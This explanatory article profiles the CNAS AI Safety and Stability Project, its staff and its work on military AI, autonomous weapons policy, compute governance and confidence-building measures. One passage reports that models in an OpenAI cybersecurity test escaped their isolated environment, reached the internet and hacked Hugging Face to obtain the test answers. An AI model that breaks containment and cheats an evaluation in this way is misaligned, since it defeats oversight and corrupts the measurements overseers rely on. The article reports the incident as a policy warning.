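# The people of the CNAS AI Safety and Stability Project: Paul Scharre, Bill Drexel and colleagues

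## What is the project, and who has worked on it?

The AI Safety and Stability Project is a research effort at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that has worked on defence and foreign policy since 2007. It studies what can go wrong when governments, and armed forces in particular, adopt artificial intelligence. CNAS launched the project in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The project's name and much of its staff have since changed.

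### The launch in 2022

CNAS (2022) said it started the project because AI systems could fail in ways their users did not expect, and because in a military competition what one country did with AI could make every other country less secure. Paul Scharre, then CNAS's director of studies and already known for his writing on autonomous weapons, called the technology "powerful but brittle".

The work had three lines of effort. The first, on catastrophic failure, was to anticipate how an AI system might cause a disaster and work out how to prevent or contain it. The second concerned the Defense Department's procedures for making sure that its AI is safe and secure. These are mostly test and evaluation, the checks a military uses to establish that a system works as specified and is safe to field. The third was compute governance. Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips,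 that developers need to train and run AI systems. Few companies can make the best chips, so a government with influence over those companies also has some influence over who can build powerful AI.

Five CNAS programs shared the project, covering defence, technology, energy and economics, the Indo-Pacific, and transatlantic security. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for it. CNAS did not give the size of the grant in its announcement.

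CNAS also did not name a project director, either at the launch or later on the project's web page. The best clue to who ran it is in CNAS's staff profile *Noah Greene*. Greene, the project's research assistant, worked with four of the programs and with the "executive vice president and director of studies" to keep the lines of effort running. Scharre held that title in November 2024, according to CNAS's *Modern Battlegrounds* (2024), a notice of a podcast interview with him. So Scharre probably oversaw the project while each program's director managed the researchers in that program. This arrangement makes it hard to tell who belonged to the project, because most of the people CNAS has listed on it held posts in one of the programs and only a few had the project's name in their job title.

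### A new name and different aims

By 18 December 2025, when CNAS (2025) announced three new hires, it had renamed the project the AI Security and Stability Initiative. The project's web page still had the old name on 1 November. CNAS did not comment on the change. The British government had similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The project's aims also changed, growing from three lines of work in 2022 to five by November 2025, including one on Russia. CNAS's project page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, also listed five on 6 January 2026. It kept the line on Chinese decision-making but dropped the one on Russia and added one on economic security tools, which covers how AI spreads around the world, how American economic policy could steer that spread, and how the same policy might accidentally damage the US lead. The page no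 longer listed the Transatlantic Security Program as a participant, though it still listed the program's director, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, as an expert.

The old line of work on catastrophic failures became one on the risks of advanced AI capabilities. It covers cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and the financial sector, and it adds misalignment and loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and that they may be unable to stop it. In 2022 CNAS had worried mostly about systems too unreliable to do their job, but by 2026 it was also worried about systems capable enough to work against the people running them. CNAS soon published a report on the subject, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* (2026).

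The new description also has more about American advantage. Compute governance is now meant to preserve US "advantage and leverage" over computing hardware. In 2022 CNAS had called for stability "among all nations" and for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or a code of conduct that states take to lower the risk of accidental conflict. The 2026 description includes no such measures. The project added loss of control at the same time as it took its new name, so the name does not signal a retreat from safety. But its idea of stability had become narrower and centred on China.

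### Who came and went

CNAS announced its December 2025 hires. The dates below for most other arrivals, and for all departures, come from publications and archived copies of CNAS web pages. An archived copy shows only that someone was listed that day; the person may have arrived long before or left soon after. The word "by" marks these dates. A dash means that CNAS's staff pages don't list where the person went next.

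| Person | Role | First evidence | Last evidence | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scharre | Director of studies; later executive vice president | 17 August 2022 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |
| Noah Greene | Research assistant on the project | By July 2023 | 2025; "former" by 1 November | — |
| Michael Depp | Research associate on the project | By January 2024 | 6 January 2026 | — |
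| Caleb Withers | Research associate, then AI policy researcher, technology program | By January 2024 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |
| Tim Fist | Adjunct senior fellow by June 2025, technology program | By January 2024 | 18 November 2026 | Still an adjunct; main post at the Institute for Progress |
| Bill Drexel | Fellow, technology program | By June 2024 | 2025; "former" by 1 November | — |
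| Janet Egan | Senior fellow and deputy director, technology program | By October 2024 | On staff 27 July 2026 | Adjunct by 18 November 2026; main post — |
| Josh Wallin | Fellow, Defense Program | By March 2025 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |
| Daniel Remler | Senior fellow, technology program | 18 December 2025 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |
| James Sanders | Research associate, technology program | 18 December 2025 | On staff 27 May 2026 | Adjunct by 18 November 2026; main post — |
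| Liam Epstein | Research assistant on the project | 18 December 2025 | 27 May 2026 | — |
| Ben Hayum | Research assistant, then AI policy researcher, technology program | By 9 March 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |
| Maria Dooling | Associate fellow, AI Security and Stability | By 18 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Still at CNAS |

For several people, the first date is that of an early publication, so they may have started earlier. That publication is the report *Secure, Governable Chips* for Withers and Fist, the report *Catalyzing Crisis* for Drexel, and an article with Scharre on AI and nuclear stability for Depp.

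Turnover has been highest among people who worked for the project itself. Greene, Depp and Epstein all had the project's name in their job titles, and CNAS no longer lists any of them. Researchers with a post in one of the programs have tended to stay or to become adjunct fellows, a status CNAS gives to affiliates whose main job is usually elsewhere. For example, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives Fist's main post as director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The boundary between the project and the programs is loose. Wallin's title is in the Defense Program, but his profile at the legal and security publication Lawfare, *Joshua Wallin*, describes his research as part of the project.

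Two CNAS researchers who wrote on closely related questions are missing from the table. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, joined the Pentagon in April 2022, four months before the project's launch. CNAS's *Michael Horowitz* page lists him as a former adjunct senior fellow of the technology program, with no role on the project. The project page recommends a paper on confidence-building measures that he wrote with Scharre, but it came out in 2021, before the project began. Megan Lamberth, who wrote with Scharre on arms control for AI, was an associate fellow of the same program, and CNAS's *Megan Lamberth* page also lists no project role.

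### What the newer staff have published

Most of the people who joined from late 2025 onwards came from work on AI itself. Sanders had studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure at the research organisation Epoch AI. Epstein had worked on compute governance at Cambridge. According to CNAS's *Ben Hayum* page, Hayum had been a doctoral student in computer science, working on AI security and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Dooling's earlier research was on AI and nuclear arms control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Maria Dooling* page. The exception was Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology.

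Remler is the sole author of *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of China's advanced AI. He describes the threat to the United States as serious and growing.

In Sanders's main publication, CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), he, Egan and Rory Madigan argue that the main limit on building AI data centres has moved from electricity to chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so supply in 2026 depends on decisions that a few firms made years earlier. Overbuilding after the pandemic had been costly for chipmakers, so TSMC and the big memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI companies rose sharply.

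From this the three authors conclude that chip exports are zero-sum for now, meaning each chip that goes to China is one fewer for American and allied companies. They apply this even to older chips such as Nvidia's H200, which need the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer ones. Their best evidence is from March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales to China and Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to its newest chips, which American firms had already ordered. They want Washington to sell freely to allies, tighten controls on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and require chips to report their location. They also want more public money for researchers, since Congress had approved $30 million for academic computing in a year when the largest technology companies planned to spend about $690 billion.

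The zero-sum argument holds only while chips are scarce. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought a shortage could last until 2030. If supply does catch up, the case for withholding chips from China has to rest on what China would do with them, an argument the authors also make but in much less detail.

Hayum works on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions with little human supervision. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) responds to a request for advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and confirm that they have fixed it, but an agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so nobody can test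 it exhaustively or be sure that a fix has worked. Much of the paper's advice therefore concerns how an organisation deploys an agent. It lists ten things to check, including which inputs the agent reads, what it has permission to do, how well it is isolated from sensitive systems, and when a human must approve its actions. Hayum, Egan and Withers are more worried about networks of agents. They cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single corrupted agent spread the corruption through a simulated network of a million agents within 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations, though they grant that real networks are less uniform.

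Four months later, an accident at OpenAI tested part of this advice. Egan and Ruby Scanlon recount it in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models in an isolated environment. The models found unknown flaws in the software around them, reached a computer with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hayum and colleagues had written that security risk is not an inherent property of a model, meaning that the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. That is still true, but here the models' hacking skill defeated the isolation, and a deployment checklist is weaker protection against a model that can undo the items on it. Egan and Scanlon go further than the March advice. They propose mandatory incident reporting, government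 oversight of models that companies use internally before release, and raising CAISI's annual budget from roughly $10 million to between $59 million and $100 million.

Epstein and Dooling have no known CNAS byline.

### The AI Policy Lab, funding and industry ties

On 10 November 2026 CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab, which it called "a major expansion" of its work on AI and national security. Much like the project, the lab brings together CNAS's technology, defence, regional and economic researchers, and it adds workshops and partnerships with industry. The project page listed 11 experts in January 2026. CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* lists 26 people, half of them adjuncts, including seven of those 11. Dooling is the only one whose title still includes the words "AI Security and Stability".

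One of the adjuncts is Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CNAS states his employer next to his name. The connection matters because CNAS researchers write about Anthropic and its competitors, and some of their recommendations would help those companies. Keeping scarce chips out of China, for instance, would leave more for American developers. Other recommendations, such as mandatory incident reports and oversight of unreleased models, would increase the same companies' expenses and restrict what they can do. The connection is a reason to read CNAS's work on AI companies with some care, but this evidence does not show that Anthropic has influenced any of it.

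*Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Withers and two co-authors, ends with a statement of CNAS's policy. Under this policy, CNAS keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its research and takes no institutional positions, so each report expresses only its authors' views. CNAS does no lobbying and publishes the names of all its donors once a year. Coefficient Giving funded the paper, as it does the project. The policy establishes who has the final say over a text and lets readers see who is paying. It does less to address the concern that when any think tank has one main funder for a subject, the funder's interests may shape which questions get studied.

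## What has Paul Scharre done, and what does he argue?

Paul Scharre had written for years about two of the project's main themes before it began, accidents with military AI and the pressure that rival armed forces put on one another. He came to both subjects through his work as a soldier and then as a Pentagon official.

### From the Rangers to CNAS

Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion, part of the US Army's special operations forces, and did several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. His unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007. He told TIME in 2023 that he had expected a technician in a padded suit to defuse it, but the army sent a small robot instead.

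His interest in AI was older. He told the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that he had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the late 1990s and found his predictions of ever more powerful machines fascinating but crazy. Ten years later they seemed less crazy. By then the US military had, more or less by accident, sent thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan for bomb disposal and surveillance. Pentagon planners then imagined increasingly autonomous robots in nearly every role, and nobody was sure what that autonomy should mean for armed robots.

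From 2008 to 2013 Scharre worked as a civilian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which makes policy for the Defense Department. According to CNAS's *Paul Scharre* page, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He joined CNAS as a fellow in 2014, took over its technology program in 2017 and became vice president and director of studies in April 2021. CNAS (2021) said the new job covered its research agenda, publications and research staff. By March 2024 he was executive vice president.

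### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, sorts weapons by what the operator decides. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may do the rest. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Scharre's usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one it finds. Whoever launches a Harpy knows that it will attack a radar, but not which one. A weapon can count as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it.

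Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify those levels, but in 2018 the US government explained at United Nations talks that they depend on the weapon and the setting, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander who understands the weapon, knows what is in the area and decides to launch may therefore meet the requirement, even if nobody approves the individual strike.

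Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers have to check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack in the time its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for human input. The main exemption from this review in 2012 was for supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review if there was an urgent military need.

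The directive permits an autonomous weapon that passes the review, including one designed to kill people. Many people wrongly believe that it bans autonomous weapons, or that it requires a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. The review may still have discouraged the military from proposing autonomous weapons. Frank Kendall, one of the reviewers in the Obama administration, told Scharre that nobody had brought him anything close to a lethal autonomous weapon.

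The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the two definitions and the rule on human judgment almost unchanged. The new version requires weapons that use AI to comply with the AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. It set up a working group to help officials with the reviews and added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against attack by other machines. It also changed some of the reviewers, partly because the Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two.

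Scharre wrote a CNAS guide to the revised directive. About a year later, he told the Carnegie Council that around 2009 people in the Pentagon had been asking how much autonomy they would accept in an armed machine, and that the question still had no answer.

### A child with a radio

*Army of None* (2018), Scharre's first book, is about that question. Its best-known story is from Afghanistan, where he was with a small sniper team in the mountains near the Pakistani border. A girl of about five or six came out of a village with some goats and walked a slow loop around the soldiers, watching them. They heard what they later realised was her radio. Taliban fighters arrived some time after she left.

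The law of war sets no minimum age for lawful targets. A person can be targeted for taking part in the fighting, which includes scouting for fighters. On Scharre's reading, the soldiers could lawfully have shot the girl, and a robot that followed the law perfectly might have done so. He writes that nobody on the team suggested shooting her, and that they still didn't consider it when they later discussed what to do if the same thing happened again.

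Some lawyers would object to this reading. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that soldiers should use no more force than they need, and a team that could have stopped a small child and taken her radio did not need to shoot. Governments disagree about whether the law demands this. An engineer could give a robot a stricter rule than the law does, such as never to fire on children. But such rules would cover only the cases someone had thought of in advance, and Scharre's team had not thought of this one until the girl appeared.

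Human judgment also fails, as the title of Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) acknowledges. Like Scharre, Ramos draws on service as a Ranger in Afghanistan to argue for keeping human judgment. In *Army of None*, Scharre responds to the problem of human error partly with an argument about scale. If one soldier misreads a situation, the next may read it differently, but a thousand copies of a machine share the same flaw and can keep repeating the mistake until someone notices and manages to stop them.

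Much of the book is therefore about accidents. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the aircraft for missiles. People were supervising those batteries, but Scharre argues that supervision does little good if the operators trust the machine too much or have only seconds to question it.

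He also worries about what happens when two sides' machines react to each other. He compares this to the stock market, where trading programs respond in milliseconds and have set off sudden crashes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he asked whether armies could stumble into a "flash war" in the same way. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but he notes in the book that nobody has the power to do the same in a war.

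In the same October 2025 interview, he talked about a "battlefield singularity", a phrase from Chinese military writing for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes the world as "hurtling toward" this point, but Scharre himself expected it to take decades. He also did not expect robots to make war bloodless, since he thought people would probably still have to suffer and die before governments agreed to stop fighting.

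### The dispute over a ban

Two days before the Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Human Rights Watch then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups.

Part of their case rests on the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters. This often means reading people's intentions. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A person can understand that scene, but the report expresses doubt that a robot ever would. Soldiers must also judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, a judgment that is hard to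 reduce to a calculation.

The campaigners also ask who would answer for an unlawful killing. A court can't punish a robot, and the commander and the programmer could both say they had not foreseen what it would do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early version of this argument in 2007. Finally, the campaigners argue that it would be wrong to let even a robot that never made mistakes decide to kill someone, because it doesn't understand what a life is worth.

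Scharre takes the moral argument seriously, as the story of the girl shows, but he thinks the legal argument goes too far. The law of war governs what people do with weapons. A commander who sends a Harpy over open sea against enemy warships may be acting lawfully, because there are no civilians there to mistake for fighters. So the danger depends on the weapon and where it is used, and the legal argument does not support a ban on the whole category.

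He also doubts that a complete ban would work. He concludes from the history of arms control that bans tend to last when people find a weapon horrible, when it has little military value and when only a few countries need to agree. People may find autonomous weapons horrible, but the weapons could be very useful to militaries, and many countries could build them. Cheating would also be easy to hide, since the difference between a drone that waits for permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. A country that kept to the treaty would have to trust rivals whose weapons it could not inspect.

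*Army of None* therefore considers more modest agreements. Countries could ban only autonomous weapons that target people, agree on rules of the road to prevent accidental clashes, or adopt a general principle about human judgment in war. Scharre thinks a ban on weapons that target people has a better chance than a total ban. Armies want machine speed mainly for fighting other machines, such as missiles, so they would give up less.

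The two sides have since moved closer. The campaign now wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control, and that regulates the rest. The ban on weapons that target people is close to one of Scharre's own options. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether enough of the big military powers would sign and comply. The evidence so far supports Scharre's pessimism. The UN talks began in 2014 under a convention that works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that he didn't know whether countries would ever reach one.

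Meanwhile, the technology has kept advancing. Scharre described a visit to Ukraine, where jamming was cutting the link between drones and their pilots and pushing companies to build drones that could operate alone. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, raises the concern that armies already use AI to direct weapons with very little human oversight. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would not do much about that, because the person could still accept whatever target the software proposes. In a related argument, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, urges lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than simply whether it is autonomous.

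### Four battlegrounds and no arms race

Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about national power more widely. In the industrial revolution, a country's power depended partly on its coal and steel, and later on its oil. Scharre identifies four equivalents for AI: data, computing hardware, skilled people, and institutions. By institutions he means the organisations, including armed forces, that turn the other three into something useful.

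He sees the US government struggling most with institutions. He told the Carnegie Council that in 1960 the Defense Department paid for 36 per cent of the world's research and development, so it could decide that rockets were important and the technology would follow. Its share is now about 3 per cent. Private companies develop AI, and the Pentagon has to buy it from them through a procurement system built for ships and aircraft. Chinese companies can get much of the same commercial technology. A country could therefore have the world's best AI companies and still have an army that uses AI badly.

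The book is meant to help the United States stay ahead. It warns that if the country moves too slowly, it could lose its military lead to "a rising and revisionist China". Scharre nonetheless rejects the phrase "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he uses the term as scholars of international relations do, for rivals that drive up each other's military spending at an unusual rate. Military spending on AI did not fit that definition. He told the Carnegie Council that the best independent estimates he knew of put it at about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, which he said was "not even a priority".

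Scharre admits that this is an argument about a word, but it matters in practice. If officials believe they are in an arms race, they may skip tests to field a system before the other side does. The other side sees this and hurries too. Both can end up with weapons they don't trust, even though neither has spent much. Faster weapons create a similar problem, since keeping up means leaving less time for human decisions. Scharre fears this kind of competition and thinks that talk of an arms race makes it worse.

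His argument is weak where it relies on spending, because budgets can change. If rivals began to raise their military AI spending quickly in response to each other, the label "arms race" would fit. TIME's profile reports his concern that without regulation or treaties, the world could still end up in a dangerous arms race. CNAS's page about him also uses the phrase, listing a podcast episode in which he "Explains the Global AI Arms Race".

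Wanting to win is in some tension with wanting everyone to slow down enough to test their systems. Scharre seems to think the United States should compete hard for chips and talent but still refuse to field systems it hasn't tested. He told TIME that worrying about accidents put him in a minority among national security experts, who tend to care most about staying ahead.

### A million times GPT-4

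By 2024 Scharre was also writing about the most advanced civilian models. In CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he estimated how much compute developers would use to train them over the following decade. He concluded that by the late 2020s or early 2030s it could be about 1,000 times the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known advanced model.

Scharre extended current trends. He first projected the amount of computation, then allowed for algorithmic progress, meaning better techniques that get the same result from less computation. If algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient and developers use 1,000 times more computation, the result is the same as using a million times more computation with the old algorithms. This combined figure is called "effective compute", and the report's main projection is a million times the effective compute of GPT-4.

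CNAS (2024) was less careful in its press release, announcing in the headline that AI models would be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". The report gives a later and vaguer date, and its million-fold figure is for effective compute, which is an input. Models improve with more compute, but nobody has shown that a million times as much makes a model a million times better at any task.

The projection has held up so far on raw compute. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, so reaching 1,000 times its compute by 2030 would take growth of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2025 would have used about 13 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly 25 times as much. Developers were ahead of that pace, so growth could slow somewhat as training becomes more expensive and still meet the projection.

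The report advised policymakers to account for this growth when writing rules. Governments had just begun to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the first such threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order's general threshold was about five times the compute that GPT-4 is thought to have used. If Scharre's projection is right, a top model in 2030 would use about 200 times the threshold amount, and many ordinary models would exceed it too.

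Since 2024, developers have found that they can improve a model by training it to reason for longer and by letting it use more compute while it works on an answer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that AI systems' abilities increasingly depend on this running compute and on the software around the model, and that rules tied to training compute could soon be out of date. Even if Scharre's forecast is right about the amount of compute, it could therefore help regulators identify dangerous models less than he had hoped.

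### The AGI Moment

Scharre's view of what might go wrong has broadened over time. In *Army of None*, the typical danger was a weapon that did something stupid very fast. In 2023 he told TIME that he feared industrial accidents as well as military ones, and that some AI systems might be "too dangerous to build or deploy", though it was too early to know. "I don't know why more people aren't worried," he said. The 2024 report recommended that governments prepare for far more powerful systems within ten years, even without a fundamental breakthrough in AI science.

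CNAS published his report *The AGI Moment* on 21 September 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. The report opens by stating that the age of AI has arrived and that what this means "is not yet clear". It describes general-purpose AI as moving steadily towards human-level performance, whereas four years earlier he had described AI as "brittle", among other things.

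## What have Horowitz, Lamberth, Depp and Wallin contributed on military AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how armed forces adopt new technology and how this shifts power between countries. He shares Scharre's fear that military AI could start a war by accident and has looked for ways governments could lower the risk without a treaty.

The two men set out the problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The paper came out of an older project with a similar name, the *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, whose page describes a two-year effort with money from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation.

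### How a war could start by accident

Ships and aircraft from rival countries often meet in disputed areas such as the South China Sea, and their governments rely on the crews to use common sense. A captain can understand an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous boat can only follow its programming, and because its programmers could not foresee every crisis, it might open fire when no sensible captain would, even without malfunctioning.

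The other side then has to guess what the shot meant. Governments already have this problem with human crews, who don't always do what their leaders want. With a machine, it is also possible that nobody intended the action.

The boat may also be out of radio contact, since one reason to make it autonomous is to let it work without a reliable link. Its owners then can't call it back, even if their leaders have agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they hadn't yet heard that their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

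Machine learning systems need many examples to learn from, and there are hardly any for rare events such as a nuclear attack. A system can also do well in trials and then fail when conditions change. Testing would catch some of these faults, but countries that fear falling behind may cut it short.

Horowitz and Scharre think AI could make war less likely as well as more likely. Better intelligence could give leaders a more accurate picture of a rival's strength and discourage them from a war they would otherwise have misjudged.

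### Rules for machines that meet at sea

They looked to the Cold War for remedies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their navies. These measures required little trust because both governments wanted to avoid a war neither had chosen.

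The 2021 paper has a long list of confidence-building measures for AI. Horowitz and Scharre offer them as ideas to examine and don't formally recommend any of them. These are the main ones, apart from an incidents agreement:

| Measure | What states would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial talks | Let academics from rival countries discuss military AI | The talks commit governments to nothing |
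| Talks between militaries | Let officers ask each other how a system will behave | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written principles for military AI | It may be too vague to matter, or negotiations may collapse over details |
| Openness about testing | Publish how they test, without technical details of the weapons | A rival could learn to build more effective weapons |
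| Markings | Use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a craft is | A state could lie, or others could misread the signal |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain places | The riskiest places are often the ones that states both claim |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out any automatic launch | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want one |

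An incidents agreement would adapt the 1972 rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. If China and the United States both planned to send autonomous boats into the same disputed waters, they would tell each other beforehand and program the boats to follow agreed rules, such as firing only if another vessel fires first. If a boat still did something strange, officers could use a hotline to ask whether anyone had ordered it. The agreement is meant to prevent a fight that starts because a boat makes a threatening move nobody intended and the other navy mistakes it for an attack and responds.

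Such rules are easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because other navies can watch what a boat does without inspecting its software.

The agreement could still fail. Countries tend to break rules that put their own forces at a serious disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law on attacking merchant ships suited surface vessels, but a submarine had to surface to comply, which left it open to attack. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule about firing second also works only if the boat can tell that someone has fired at it, and AI can get this wrong in unfamiliar conditions. And people using the hotline might learn that a boat had made a mistake but have no way to stop it.

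Similar agreements have a mixed record. China and the United States signed agreements on safety at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent clashes in the Himalayas in 2020, but both sides mostly avoided using firearms, as they had agreed, which probably kept the death toll down. An incidents agreement for autonomous systems might likewise make some confrontations less deadly without preventing them.

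### Whose weapons should work?

If the United States shares methods for testing military AI with China, Chinese systems become less likely to cause an accident but more effective in a war. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only general procedures, but leave open whether a rival's reliable weapons are more dangerous than its unreliable ones.

Josh Wallin, of CNAS's Defense Program, works on the American side of this problem. His report *Safe and Effective* (2025) is about how the Defense Department tests AI and autonomous systems. *Lessons in Learning* (2025) is about interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers or services to exchange information and operate together. Both subjects matter to the incidents agreement. A promise not to fire first means little if nobody has tested whether a boat can recognise an attack, and boats that can't share information may not behave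 consistently. In September 2026 Wallin and Carlton Haelig published *Behind the Front Line*, on the military's use of AI agents.

### The Political Declaration

The ideas in the 2021 paper soon reached people in government. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended several similar measures. Horowitz and Scharre had both consulted for it. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz said he was sometimes sceptical about formal arms control for AI, since nobody had arms control for electricity. But he thought governments could reduce the risk from particular uses.

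Horowitz had a chance to try this in 2022, when he joined the Pentagon to run its new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He also served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Michael C. Horowitz* page. Much of his work there was about adopting technology faster, including the Replicator Initiative, a plan to give American troops large numbers of cheap drones by August 2025. Krueger (2025), in a profile for Penn's alumni magazine, quotes him saying that his biggest concern on entering government was that it was "resting on its laurels".

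In February 2023 the United States announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. Krueger reports that Horowitz wrote it. He told her that one source was an article he had written with a former Penn undergraduate, probably Lauren Kahn. Kahn co-wrote *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with Horowitz and Casey Mahoney, and *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021) with Horowitz. But Steene, who was one of the officials involved, and Jenks (2023) credit many people in the Defense and State departments, along with allies, in a commentary with the same title as the declaration.

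The final version has ten measures. States should review whether their military AI complies with international law, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and try to reduce unintended bias. They should define what each system is for, test it throughout its life and train the people who use it. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to carry out these measures, publish information about how they do so, and keep discussing them with each other.

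The declaration is not legally binding and gives other countries no way to check compliance. It says that the methods and data behind a system should be open to audit, but only by a country's own defence staff. As a confidence-building measure, it therefore depends largely on countries already trusting each other.

Several of the measures come from the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *AI and International Stability* reprints these principles in an appendix. Megan Lamberth helped with the paper's production and design but did not write it. She worked mainly on US technology strategy. She and Martijn Rasser wrote *Taking the Helm* (2021), which called for a national technology strategy to compete with China.

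No other country publicly endorsed the first version of the declaration. The United States revised it, and more than 30 states had joined by November 2023. Michael Depp, the project's research associate, welcomed this but argued in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) that an agreement among countries that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". He thought the United States also had to persuade undecided governments if it wanted to change what governments do. He named Norway and the Philippines as priorities because American forces might want to operate autonomous systems with them or from their territory, and either country could refuse if it considered those systems unsafe.

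The number of endorsers grew to 54 by the first full meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and to 58 that November. China and Russia were not among them. Horowitz put the number at 60 in 2026.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the declaration's meetings and working groups ended with the change of administration in 2025. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, on the grounds that the resolution could lead to global control over the technology. The declaration's final text includes a promise to keep discussing the measures, though Depp had written that it was dropped. Depp had also argued that the omission hardly mattered, because a state committed enough to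 sign would carry on anyway, but the United States, which wrote the declaration, stopped holding the discussions.

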